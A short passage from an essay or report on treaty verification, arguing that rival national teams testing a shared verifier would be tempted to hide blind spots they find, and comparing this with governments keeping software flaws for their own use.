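Rival states testing a shared treaty verifier would also be tempted to hide the flaws they found. Anderson notes that the American government prefers to hear about some software faults first, so that its agencies can exploit them for a while. Similarly, a national team that found a blind spot in the verifier could report it and lose a way to cheat, or keep quiet and let the other side believe that the verifier had passed. Mixed or neutral teams would find it harder to hide a flaw, but every member would still go home knowing what the team had found.
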